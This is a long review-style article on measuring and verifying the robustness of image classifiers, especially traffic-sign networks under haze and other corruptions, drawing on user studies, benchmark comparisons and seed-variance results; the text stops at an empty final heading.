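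In one scene labelled "Stop", a car blocks the road, and the first edit removes it. After that edit, people thought the label should be "Move", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, changed its answer. DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, changed its label only after six edits, by which time the generator had also removed a pavement and a building and added a halo.

In a small survey, volunteers expected the label to change after an average of 2.2 edits to DenseNet's images, but it took an average of 5.2. Spanos and colleagues conclude that such networks don't reason in terms of objects as people do. If so, an explanation based on objects may be easy to understand but wrong about the network.

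The generated pictures can have faults, so the network may have reacted to a halo or smudge rather than the missing car. According to the survey table, 59.7 percent of DenseNet's final pictures looked correct to people, compared with 30.2 percent for another network, EfficientNet. (The text calls the 59.7 percent incorrect, but it also calls EfficientNet's result the worst, which fits only the table.) The method also doesn't prove that its edits are the fewest needed to change the network's answer. It guarantees only that the full list of edits for matching the other image's objects has the smallest total change. A few edits from that list, or different ones, might be enough.

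A generator can also remove the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compares an automatic check for this with the judgements of seven people on 699 generated images. The check passed 79 images in which people no longer saw the object, and rejected 99 in which they did. Someone should therefore look at each generated image before an engineer counts it as a classifier failure.

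### A test with engineers at Bosch

The best evidence on working engineers comes from a study of a different kind of counterexample, one that didn't involve image classifiers. In *A user study for evaluation of formal verification results and their explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied automotive engineers at Bosch who use model checkers, which are programs that test whether a system design meets its written requirements. If the design doesn't, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of system states that leads to the violation.

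Of the 41 engineers who answered an initial survey, 34 thought that such methods were at least probably usable in real development, but many saw the difficulty of understanding them as an obstacle. Thirteen engineers then took part in an experiment. They first looked for the fault in an airbag design using the model checker's raw output. They then watched a video about a new kind of explanation and used one to look for the fault in a power steering design. The explanation listed the conflicting requirements and the components they belonged to, highlighted the faulty states and described what the system should have done.

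| | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found all the faulty requirements | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Also gave the correct reason | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Also proposed a correct repair | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The second and third rows include engineers who found only some of the faulty requirements. The improvement is large, and the engineers said the second design was harder. But there was no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The explanation also listed the faulty requirements, so the repairs are a more convincing result than the first row.

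The engineers' confidence rose more than their accuracy. All 13, including the four who had missed part of the fault, agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they understood it. An engineer's satisfaction with a display is therefore weak evidence that the display works.

### Reading a classifier's errors

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test with images. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs, most of which contained objects that a network had failed to detect. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". Johnson and colleagues then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points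 lower than on the object in general.

Only 70 of the 136 descriptions that could be checked (51 percent) were correct. The share was 73 percent when an algorithm called Domino had grouped the photographs, 49 percent with a second algorithm, and 35 percent with a random selection of errors. Paterson and colleagues suggest examining the outliers in DeepCert's plot for shared features, and random errors are a fair stand-in for those outliers. An engineer who looks for shared features by eye may well find a pattern that isn't real.

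The students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the groups the two algorithms had made. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

A group of errors leaves out the images the network read correctly. If ten misread signs all have snow on them, the network may still read a hundred other snowy signs correctly. Several students asked to see more images to test their ideas. An engineer could do the same for outliers in haze by finding other signs with the suspected feature and plotting their limits too.

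Sietzen and colleagues gave Perturber to five machine learning researchers, three of them co-authors of the paper, and tested a selection of their impressions. Two of the researchers noticed that a network trained on counterexamples was very sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues then tested a different network, trained in the same general way, on photographs with misleading backgrounds. It got 12.3 percent right, little better than the 11.1 percent expected from guessing, while an ordinary network got 22.3 percent. The study doesn't show how many of the untested impressions were wrong.

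An engineer's eyesight is not much help in predicting a model's errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) finds that one person's mistakes on distorted images predict another person's answers better than they predict any model's. An engineer who can still read a hazed sign has therefore learned little about whether the network can.

Explanations only slightly improve people's predictions of a classifier's answers. In *AtomEx* (2026), people used simple scorecards to predict a vision model's yes-or-no answers and were right on 60.4 percent of photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the three photographs where the scorecard and the model disagreed, people followed the scorecard 70 percent of the time. A simplified display can therefore mislead most where it differs from the classifier, as a class average does for an unusually weak sign.

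The choice of examples also affects how well people spot wrong labels. *EPIC* (2025) explains labels with typical example images, and its users were confident about correct labels but struggled to spot wrong ones. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people recognised wrong labels better when they saw examples typical of the class than when they saw the most similar ones. Similarly, the counterexample with the smallest change may not be the most informative.

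Other studies measured something easier. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) found that an interactive display of counterexamples worked well as a teaching tool for 12 learners. All four practitioners in *HiBug2* (2025) preferred its error groups to those from an earlier tool, but nobody checked whether their conclusions were correct. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used mock-up explanations with 24 people, so it could not test whether they understood a real classifier.

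### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether engineers judge a classifier more accurately after seeing its smallest-change counterexamples. A useful experiment would give engineers a realistic task, in which each receives weather records for a site, chooses one of two traffic-sign networks for it, and estimates how often that network will fail.

Some engineers would see only the robustness curves. Others would also see a panel of class averages, or individual counterexamples with the full plot of limits. Another group would see the curves with ordinary hazed pictures, chosen without regard to the label. If that group did just as well, the benefit would come from seeing haze rather than from the counterexamples.

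The engineers would then predict the network's labels for new hazed signs. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) calls this ability simulatability, and counts an answer as right if it matches the model's label, even when the model is wrong. The experiment should score this ability separately from whether the engineer can read the sign. Some networks should have a default label for blank pictures or be very weak on a few signs, because averages conceal these faults. Confidence ratings would show whether a display makes engineers more confident without making them more accurate, as may have happened at Bosch.

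Finding enough engineers would be hard. If each engineer made a single choice, detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent correct would take about 150 engineers per display. Kaleeswaran and colleagues thought that looking for even 30 to 40 suitable engineers within one company was too ambitious. A more practical study would have each engineer judge several pairs of networks with different displays in random order, much as Johnson and colleagues had every student read groups from all three sources.

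### What a sound display contains

Until someone runs that experiment, the best approach is to include whatever would prevent the known mistakes. The table shows what a display could contain for the weakest of the six 70 km/h signs. The haze limit and the proof come from Paterson and colleagues, but the wrong label, the scores and the weather are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Last correct image | Haze level 0.223 |
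| First wrong image | Haze level 0.225 |
| Labels | "70 km/h" becomes "30 km/h" |
| Correct label's lead | 4.0 in clear air, 1.5 at level 0.1, 0.2 at 0.2, −1.1 at 0.3 |
| Place in the distribution | Lowest of six limits, which run up to 0.810 |
| Expected operating range | Haze from 0 to 0.3, above 0.225 for 2 percent of the time |
| Minimality | Proved by a verifier, to within 0.002 |

The last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one look the same. No colour value differs between them by more than 0.002, about half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Seeing them together should stop an engineer from looking for a visible cause at the exact point where the label changes. The unchanged original belongs beside them to show how much haze it took to change the label.

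Scores at the limit reveal little, because the top two labels are almost tied there by definition. Scores at several levels show how the correct label's lead changes on the way to the limit. If that label is barely ahead from level 0.05 onwards, a slightly different camera might cause the error at a much lower level. If its lead is large until just before the limit, the limit is probably more dependable.

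How an engineer should read the other rows depends on the last one. If the limit came only from a search, the heading should be "first error found", with a list of the levels tested.

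## Whether the measures agree on which classifier is more robust

If every measure put classifiers in the same order, engineers could use the cheapest one and ignore the dispute over which is right.

### Two proven limits for the same sign

Paterson and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to find both the smallest haze level and the smallest ℓ∞ change for the same pictures, so a weak search can't explain any disagreement between the two measures. They did this for 1A and 1B, their two smallest speed-limit networks, on 30 pictures of 70 km/h signs, and published the values for six of the pictures.

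| Sign | ℓ∞, 1A | ℓ∞, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On signs 4 and 52, network 1B withstands a larger ℓ∞ pixel change than 1A but less haze. (The result for sign 52 comes from the paper's table; the paper's text gives the opposite.) On the other four signs, the ℓ∞ limits are equal but the haze limits differ, most on sign 114, where 1A withstands twice as much haze as 1B.

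Those four ties may not be real. The ℓ∞ limits take only three values, which match 1/512, 3/512 and 5/512 after rounding. A halving search would produce these values if it stopped once its search interval was narrower than 0.002. If so, the true limit behind a printed 0.002 could be anywhere between 0 and 0.002, and one of two tied networks might withstand several times as much pixel change as the other. This coarseness hardly matters for haze, where the limits are about a hundred times larger.

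A variation on the two-pixel classifier shows how the two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. The original, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, labels the white image (1, 1) "light" until an ℓ∞ change of 0.71 or a dark-haze level of 0.83. The variation, f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.6, also labels that image "light". Darkening the first pixel by 0.47 changes its label, but the same haze doesn't do so until level 0.93. Haze darkens both pixels, and in this classifier darkening the second partly offsets darkening the first, whereas a pixel search can darken only the first.

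The two measures agree better on which pictures are fragile. Within one network, the table has 23 pairs of signs with different ℓ∞ limits, and in 18 of them the sign with the larger limit also withstands more haze. A picture that a network labels by a wide margin probably tends to withstand most kinds of change.

These results don't give a rate of disagreement between 1A and 1B, because Paterson and colleagues selected the six signs. The limits for the other 24 signs would make it possible to calculate one.

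### Rankings that change with the distance limit

Rankings can differ even under a single norm. Tang and colleagues (2021) found that transformers, a newer network design, were more robust to pixel changes than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues (2021) found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute the conflict to the two studies' different distance limits and recommend comparing whole robustness curves instead.

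Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their 30 classifiers at ten distance limits and ranked the classifiers at each limit to measure how much the rankings changed. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places across the ten limits. In ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places.

The ranking of two classifiers reverses where their robustness curves cross. This happens with C9 and C19, two CIFAR-10 classifiers in the collection. C9's developers trained it on counterexamples in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, while C19's used only ℓ∞. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, C19 labels 70.3 percent of the images correctly and C9 labels 58.9 percent. The curves cross at a larger distance, beyond which C9 labels more images correctly.

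Some of the changes in ranking are probably less important than they sound. At very small distances the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unchanged pictures, and at very large ones nearly every picture fails, so the order depends on only a handful. Classifiers with close scores also swap places easily. For example, C4 and C19 differ by one image in 1,000 at the usual ℓ∞ limit. An 11-point lead that turns into a deficit matters more, and an engineer who saw only the score at 0.5 would have no warning of it.

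### One score for the whole curve

To avoid choosing a distance, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which divides the area under a classifier's robustness curve by the area under an ideal curve:

DOI = A / A_best

The ideal curve belongs to an imaginary classifier that does as well on each image as the best real classifier in the collection.

Suppose classifier A fails on two images at distances 0.4 and 0.6, and classifier B fails on them at 0.1 and 1.1. The area under each curve is the average distance, 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. The imaginary classifier fails at 0.4 and 1.1, an average of 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 gives A a score of 0.67 and B a score of 0.80. But if the images encountered in use are never changed by more than 0.3, A makes no mistakes and B gets half the images wrong.

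The index doesn't show this because it weights every distance equally, from zero up to the distance at which the imaginary classifier fails on its last image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a classifier is strong against small changes or large ones, and advise engineers to consider which part of the curve matters to them. In ℓ2, C9 has an index of 60.4 percent and C19 has 59.5 percent, even though C19 has a large lead at the usual limit.

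They also warn that a classifier's DOI depends on which other classifiers are in the collection. Changing the collection changes the scores but not the order, because every classifier's area is divided by the same number. Ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by average smallest distance, which is close to the measure Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2015.

The order hardly changes when the searches get more queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, it is the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. This is good evidence that the searches have converged, but it is not evidence about whether equal weights are right.

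The index also doesn't specify which norm to use, and on CIFAR-10 the ranking depends largely on that choice. C6 ranks first of 20 classifiers in ℓ∞, 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. C8, which was trained in ℓ1, ranks first in that norm and 16th in ℓ∞.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The published indices give a rank correlation between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ of only 0.05 for the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. It is 0.46 for the 12 of these trained in ℓ∞, and 0.90 for the 10 ImageNet classifiers, all trained in ℓ∞. The two rankings can therefore agree well, but apparently only among classifiers with similar training, and the ImageNet group is small.

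### From pixel changes to noise, fog and low contrast

The nearest failure and the failure rate ought to agree best when the disturbance is random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the exact relation for a straight decision boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value changes the label with probability μ, the nearest failure is at ℓ2 distance

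d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33 and the nearest failure is 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.5 away, because noise in 3,072 values adds up. A rare failure in heavy noise therefore implies a failure very close to the original picture.

Ford and colleagues tested this formula on real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the results for most images were close to it. This fits the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which worst-case training usually helped against random noise too, although they drew the noise from within the same pixel distance as the counterexamples.

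In one exception, on MNIST, a network trained on ℓ∞ counterexamples withstood small pixel changes better than an ordinary network but did worse in heavy Gaussian noise. It labelled 78.2 percent of the noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel pure black or white, which removes small changes but does little against large ones.

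Weather effects are harder still. Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the percentage of images each network labelled correctly, averaged over five strengths of corruption.

| Change | Ordinary training | Trained on counterexamples | Trained on random noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
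| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All changes | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The two specially trained networks have the best results in the bottom row, but either would be the wrong choice for a foggy site. In the lightest fog, training on counterexamples lowers accuracy by 8 points, which may be little more than the usual drop on unchanged pictures. In the thickest fog, it lowers accuracy by 32 points, from 76.6 to 44.2 percent.

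One likely reason, which Ford and colleagues did not test, is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels. At a haze level of 0.9, a brightness difference of 0.3 across an edge shrinks to 0.03. That is about the size of the pixel changes that the training teaches a network to ignore.

The last column shows that failure rates can mislead too. Training on random noise gave the best score in shot noise and by far the worst in low contrast. Choosing a network by its failure rate in noise would have led to the wrong choice for a low-contrast site, just as choosing by pixel distance might have.

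*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with traffic signs. It trained a small convolutional network on clear pictures of signs in 14 classes, with several kinds of altered copies. In the heaviest rain, accuracy was 57.9 percent after ordinary training and 54.0 percent after training on ℓ∞ counterexamples. The network was also trained on pictures from a generative model that had learned how weather alters a picture, using the versions that were hardest for it to classify. This gave 62.8 percent when the model produced severe weather and 70.2 percent when it produced milder weather. The result comes from one dataset and one small network, and the 3.9-point loss from training on ℓ∞ counterexamples is much smaller than the 12.3-point gain from training on milder weather.

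Training on pixel changes sometimes improves robustness to other kinds of change. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on ℓ1 counterexamples also helped against geometric and weather changes. Training on JPEG compression did the most harm to robustness against other changes, although real cameras compress images.

### Correlations across 326 classifiers

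Finding out how often the measures disagree requires comparing more than a few networks. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet classifiers on small pixel changes and on ordinary image damage such as blur, noise and fog. They calculated how much of its normal accuracy each classifier kept under each of the two kinds of change.

They found no significant rank correlation between the two (p = 0.84). With 326 classifiers, a p-value that high means the correlation was only about 0.01, positive or negative, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. For drawings, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles of picture, the correlation with pixel robustness was also not significant (p = 0.15).

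The near-zero figure combines opposite trends. Convolutional networks that were more robust to pixel changes tended to be less robust to ordinary damage, while in transformers the two kinds of robustness tended to increase together. The negative trend appeared in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection but not in those trained on a larger one. When Hesse and colleagues used a smaller set of models, similar to one that Liu and colleagues had studied, the correlation was 0.65. A study can therefore find strong agreement or none, depending on which classifiers it includes.

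Comparing 11 ordinary models with 11 counterparts trained on counterexamples isolates the effect of that training. The surviving share under pixel changes rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the share under ordinary damage fell from 0.66 to 0.62, which was not a statistically significant difference. These shares are relative to accuracy on unchanged pictures, which fell from 82 to 74 percent, so multiplying the averages gives roughly 54 percent accuracy on damaged pictures without the training and 46 percent with it. Liu and colleagues also found that, for a given network design, training on counterexamples lowered accuracy on most of their sets of unusual pictures.

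Hesse and colleagues measured pixel robustness with the fast gradient sign method and a repeated version of it, which are weaker than AutoAttack. One family of long training recipes scored up to 0.47 on these searches, almost as high as the models trained on counterexamples. Under AutoAttack those recipes scored 0.05 and the models trained on counterexamples scored 0.68, so the weaker searches probably missed counterexamples for the long recipes. Across all 326 classifiers, the rankings from the weaker searches and from AutoAttack had a correlation of only 0.64. Hesse and colleagues report that switching to AutoAttack left their statistically significant correlations unchanged, but most classifiers scored nearly zero under AutoAttack, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

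### What would decide between the measures

In these results, pixel distance predicts robustness to noise reasonably well but robustness to fog poorly. A proof within a pixel distance still holds for every change it covers, but a classifier's higher rank by pixel distance is no reason to expect it to rank higher in weather. The case for measuring haze directly is stronger, although a haze limit doesn't predict robustness to other changes either, as the contrast results for networks 3A and 3B show.

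Verification can't resolve the disagreement, because Marabou's limits for signs 4 and 52 are proven and still conflict. The range of changes that people tolerate can resolve some cases. If two curves cross only where people can no longer recognise the picture, an engineer whose system has to match people can ignore the crossing. Failure rates can resolve any crossing if someone supplies weights that describe the right kind of change.

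None of these studies ranks a large set of classifiers by both smallest pixel distance and smallest haze level, though doing so would take few extra queries. Scionis and colleagues already have the pixel distances for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images each, at up to 12,000 queries per image. Testing 500 haze levels on every image would catch most of the pockets of errors that halving misses, and would take about 4 percent as many queries as measuring distances in one norm did.

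Twenty classifiers are too few for a firm answer, because a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.8. With 100 classifiers, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.6. The set should include the same network designs with and without training on counterexamples, and evaluators should report the correlation separately for each group. Engineers could use pixel distance instead of measuring haze if the correlation stayed near 0.9 in every group, but they would have to measure haze itself if the correlation varied as much as it does in Hesse and colleagues' data.

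## What the evidence establishes about a classifier in use

Even if every measure ranked classifiers in the same order, the top-ranked classifier might not make the fewest mistakes once installed. A haze limit comes from a photograph altered by a formula, while the installed camera will photograph other signs in real haze.

### What follows from each result

Suppose a developer claims that a network reads every 70 km/h sign correctly in haze up to level 0.3. One valid counterexample at level 0.225 refutes that claim, but not the weaker claim that the network reads 99 percent of such signs correctly up to 0.3, because the misread sign may be among the other 1 percent.

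A search that finds nothing, or a verifier that runs out of time, leaves such a claim open.

A proof is much stronger, but it covers only one image, one range of changes and one network. A proof for white haze up to 0.2 doesn't apply to brown dust, to haze at 0.21 or to a photograph of the same sign taken a minute later. If a passing cloud has darkened every pixel by 0.05, the later photograph is outside the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), even though it may look identical to a person.

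Proofs for some images can still support a statistical claim about others. If an engineer draws 100 signs at random from a source and a verifier proves that the network reads all of them correctly in haze up to 0.2, then with 95 percent confidence the same is true of at least 97 percent of the signs from that source. This figure does not apply in a country with different signs, and it does not identify which signs the network may misread.

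Some proofs are about a modified classifier. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has at most p_B, then no change smaller than the ℓ2 distance

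R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. This guarantee belongs to the vote among the noisy copies. An engineer who saves computing time by installing the underlying network without the noise and the vote has no guarantee at all.

In *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on safety assurance, Grese and Pasareanu acknowledge that ordinary proofs cover only small regions around individual inputs. To cover larger regions, they recommend using an algorithm to divide the data into clusters that each have a single label. A verifier then works out how far from the centre of each cluster the label provably stays the same. The resulting "safe regions" include inputs that nobody has tested.

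This probably works better for networks with a few inputs, such as the example classifier that predicts how quickly a driver will react, than for photographs. The centre of a group of traffic-sign photographs is a blurred average, and most real signs will be far from it in pixel distance. A constant label also isn't necessarily correct.

### New photographs of familiar things

Researchers have to compare classifiers on real data to find out whether a larger limit goes with fewer failures in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest early comparison, of 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, as well as small pixel changes found by search. The natural ones were collections of unaltered photographs.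 One of these, ImageNetV2, was collected by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's original test set. People do about equally well on both sets, but every classifier does worse on the new one.

For networks with ordinary training, accuracy on the original photographs almost completely determines accuracy on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract what one would expect from accuracy alone, and call the remainder effective robustness:

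ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the original photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β gives the typical accuracy on the new ones for ordinary networks with the same acc₁. Suppose ordinary networks that score 80 percent on the original photographs score 70 on the new ones, and those that score 90 score 82. A network that scores 80 on the original photographs and 75 on the new ones has an effective robustness of +5 points. A network that scores 90 and 76 has an effective robustness of −6 points, although it labels slightly more of the new photographs correctly than the first network does.

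Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation, and −0.05 for pixel changes.

This does only limited damage to the case for haze limits, because ImageNetV2 tests unfamiliar photographs with no added fog or blur. There was also little to predict, since even the best of the more accurate networks beat the expected score by only one or two points. Taori and colleagues add that an average over many corruptions may hide a useful one. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted the natural results better than most, though training on them didn't make networks much more robust to new photographs.

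Most of the 2020 networks were trained only on ImageNet, while many current models are trained on pictures collected across the web, which already include blur and compression. Li and colleagues, who built the LAION-C test, point out that a high score on the older corruptions may now reflect familiarity with them. That familiarity is useful if the camera will produce ordinary blur, but a high score is less reassuring about a kind of dust or glare that the training pictures lacked.

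The relation may also differ between datasets. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that adversarial perturbations can reduce or improve robustness to new data. The outcome depends on how clearly the real features separate the classes and how strongly a misleading feature, such as the background, correlates with the label.

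### Simulated and real weather

A more direct test is to compare simulated weather with real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested the networks on ordinary street images altered with 15 standard corruptions at medium strength, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows how closely the networks' scores on the altered images matched their scores on ACDC.

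| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every kind of corruption. Even the overall claim is hard to accept without a control for ordinary accuracy.

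A network that does better in clear weather tends to do better in all weather, simulated or real, and that alone would produce a high correlation between simulated and real results. Taori and colleagues removed this effect but Agnihotri and colleagues did not, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

The rows for single conditions matter more to an engineer with a foggy site. In those rows, simulated fog predicted performance in real fog badly, and simulated frost predicted it much better. The frost corruption overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the image, which is close to DeepCert's haze formula with a picture in place of the single colour. This is mildly encouraging for DeepCert, but nobody has tested its formula in this way. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

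Realistic-looking simulations are therefore not enough to show that results carry over to real conditions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for networks that count people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until selected appearance statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs, but states that this doesn't check whether rankings of networks carry over to real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, recommends checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

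*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* reports that detectors trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained in clear weather. Flaws in the simulation, including errors in the estimated distances, may be responsible. The gains that Chaar and Weidl measured were all in synthetic fog.

None of these studies measured smallest levels. For a direct test, engineers would photograph the same signs in clear air and in fog of measured density. They would calculate each sign's haze limit from the clear photograph, then check whether the classifier misreads the signs with the lowest limits first as the real fog thickens.

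### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

A network's limits also depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, each with a different seed, and ten more to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They stopped training each digit network at 99.4 percent accuracy and each Mars network at 84 percent.

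Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image, to try to prove that no change within a given ℓ∞ distance would alter the label. The table gives the average percentage of images proved and its standard deviation across the ten seeds, for all three digit distances and three of the six Mars distances.

| Pictures | ℓ∞ distance | Average proved | Standard deviation |
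|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The accuracies of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so accuracy gives no warning of these differences.

The spread looks extreme partly because the robustness curve is steep. For the digits, the average falls by about 30 points for each extra 0.001 of distance, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001, or 14 percent, in the distance that a network withstands. The same calculation for Mars at 0.0009 gives about 14 percent. That is still enough to reverse a close comparison between two designs. Some of the variation may also reflect differences in how hard the networks are to verify, since an image without a proof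 after five minutes may have no counterexample.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on proven robustness and found that none gave confidence intervals. The largest improvements reported in these papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while the papers propose special methods and designs whose results may vary less. Their advice to report the uncertainty is still sound.

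Training ten networks and keeping the best works only if networks that do well on some images also do well on others. Le and Cao checked this by splitting the 100 images in half and comparing the networks' results on the two halves. For the digits the correlation was at least 0.966, so choosing the best network would have worked. For Mars it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. The small number of images may explain much of this weakness. Even if every Mars network were equally robust overall, testing 100 images could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points by chance, and the measured standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six distances.

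Every proof or counterexample applies to one set of weights. An engineer who retrains a network, even with the same data and recipe, or compresses it to run on a cheaper chip, has to measure its robustness again.

### Between the lens and the decision

DeepCert alters finished image files, whereas real fog changes the light before it reaches the lens. The camera then sets the exposure, reduces noise, adjusts the colours and usually compresses the picture. Suppose haze at level 0.8 shrinks every difference in brightness to a fifth, and the camera stretches the contrast back. The sign looks clear again, but the sensor's noise is five times as strong. A classifier that failed the haze test might then read the sign, and one that passed might fail because of noise that the haze formula doesn't include.

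*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs that a real camera took of 2,000 TinyImageNet pictures under different lighting and sensor settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the controlled part of the set combines three levels each of sensor sensitivity, shutter time and aperture. The brightest of these 27 combinations has about 160,000 times the nominal exposure of the darkest. The usual digital alterations of training pictures don't cover such changes, and adding the real photographs to training improved robustness even on conventional tests. But the camera was photographing a monitor, so the set covers camera settings but not weather.

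A deployed camera also sees a sign in many frames. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 percent of frames and the system takes a majority vote over five. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If the errors always occur in all five frames together, for example because of fog, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single frame. A limit for a single image doesn't show whether errors in different frames are independent.

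Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on a central frame from each video clip and then on whichever close neighbour of that frame the classifier did worst on. Networks trained on counterexamples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another, so robustness to small pixel changes carried over to small natural ones. But these networks were less accurate to begin with, and on the worst frames they scored an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the two sets than the same kind of network without that training.

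Other parts of the vehicle can correct a classifier's error or make it worse. If the classifier labels a 30 km/h sign as 80, the vehicle may use the limit from a stored map instead. But a tracker that keeps the first high-confidence label may hold the wrong limit until the next sign, long after the classifier's output is correct again. Some wrong labels are also more dangerous than others. Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, a proof that one particular wrong label can't occur within a given distance. A proof that a "30" sign is never labelled "80" may be more useful than a proof that rules out every wrong label over a smaller distance.

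### What assessors ask for

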